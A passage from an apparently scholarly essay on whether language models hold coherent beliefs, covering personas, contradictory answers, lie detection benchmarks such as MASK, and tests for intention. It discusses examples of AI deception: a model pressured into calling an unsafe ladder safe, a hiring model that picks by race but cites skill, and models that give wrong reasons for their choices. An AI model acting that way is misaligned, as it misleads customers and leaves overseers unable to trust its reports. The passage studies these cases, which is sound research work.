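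Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the strongest candidates are the instance, an instance in a particular persona, and the model in a particular persona. Whether two conflicting answers belong to one believer depends on which of these is right:

| The believer | Both answers in one conversation | Answers in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Same believer | Same believer |
| One instance | Same believer | Different believers |
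| One instance in one persona | Same believer, unless the persona changed | Different believers |
| The model in one persona | Same believer, unless the persona changed | Same believer if the persona is the same |

Personas don't automatically excuse contradictions between conversations. If the assistant is the same believer in every conversation and gives both answers, it has contradicted itself. An experimenter could check whether the persona had changed. A 2026 study of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B asked each model to play 275 roles and recorded its internal activity. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how far they were from the usual assistant. Measuring that distance while a model gives two conflicting answers would help show whether it was playing the same character both times.

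The evidence about "evil" models only partly fits the persona account. Beckmann and Butlin say that training on insecure code pushes models towards a broadly coherent evil character. But Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model didn't keep the same character across conversations. Training on a narrow task might make harmful characters more likely without determining which one appears.

Some contradictions occur within one conversation, so separate instances can't explain them. Pal and colleagues' models received new medical evidence in the same conversation as the old. Freedman and Toni's models gave the reason for a choice in the same answer as the choice, and the reason they gave was often wrong. A defender could divide the conversation further and assign each sentence to its own believer. That would remove every contradiction, but also any reason to attribute beliefs, because knowing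 what one believer thought would tell us nothing about the next. Goldstein and Lederman therefore look for entities that are coherent without dividing the system too finely.

The distinction between instances may matter little to a user, because conflicting advice is just as unhelpful whether it comes from one instance or two.

### Lies and other accusations that presuppose a belief

A model's false statement is a lie only if it contradicts something the model believes. Ren and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MASK to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Smolin and Wilder note that it rests on the explicit assumption that testers can elicit a model's beliefs and use them to judge whether it is lying.

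Suppose a prompt pressures a model to sell a ladder, and the model tells a customer that the ladder is safe. If the same model says the ladder is unsafe in all of 20 neutral conversations, its sales pitch looks like a lie. But if it says "safe" in 10 of them and "unsafe" in the other 10, it may have no settled belief for the pitch to contradict. The pressure might still have raised the share of "safe" answers from 50% to 100%. That would be a serious fault in a sales assistant, but it would be wrong to call it a lie.

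The neutral answers and the pitch also come from different instances, which might have different views of the ladder. Alternatively, the model might be playing a salesman. Asking for the model's view within the sales conversation would avoid comparing different instances, but a model willing to mislead a customer might mislead the tester too.

Lying normally requires an intention to deceive as well. Ward and colleagues propose a test for intention that uses only behaviour. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 gives different advice once it learns that an ambulance is already coming, Ward and colleagues infer that it intended the user to call one. Similarly, if the model stops praising the ladder's safety when the customer is already convinced, it was probably trying to convince them. But the test depends on some coherence, because a model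 that changes its answer after *any* change to the prompt would seem to intend many different things. An experimenter would also need to check that adding irrelevant facts doesn't change the answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a case in which a model's beliefs would matter even if nobody asked about lies. A company might let a model interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire. The model could base its recommendations on race but justify them by experience or skill. The justifications might all sound reasonable, so the company would need a way to check what the recommendations depended on.

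Coherence may also affect whether we owe a model anything. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Register (2025) argues that an entity without a basic level of coherence in its desires or values has no coherent interests. It is then hard to see how anyone could benefit or harm it.

### Rationality, prediction and reliance

Much of the dispute is easier to settle if we separate the claims that a model is rational, that it is useful to describe it as rational, and that it is safe to rely on.

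Being rational means meeting a standard, such as the axioms of probability. Even a slight violation falls short of that standard, so people are not perfectly rational, and neither is GPT-OSS-120B, which is slightly inconsistent about stock returns.

Whether it is useful to describe a model as rational depends on the task and on what other descriptions are available. The description works well for GPT-5.6 Terra deciding which patients to screen. It may work less well for the same model in a long project, and Smolin and Wilder say that researchers still need to test belief-based predictions beyond single decisions. If a model nearly always picks the first option, saying so is simpler and more accurate than calling it rational.

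Safety is also separate from coherence. A coherent agent can have false beliefs, like the forecaster in the desert town, or harmful aims, which its coherence would help it pursue. And a system can be safe to use without having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people can sometimes trust an AI system without examining its internals, for example if it reports its uncertainty reliably. If a model's decisions were inconsistent, a hospital could use only its probabilities, check them against past patients' outcomes, and apply its own threshold for screening.
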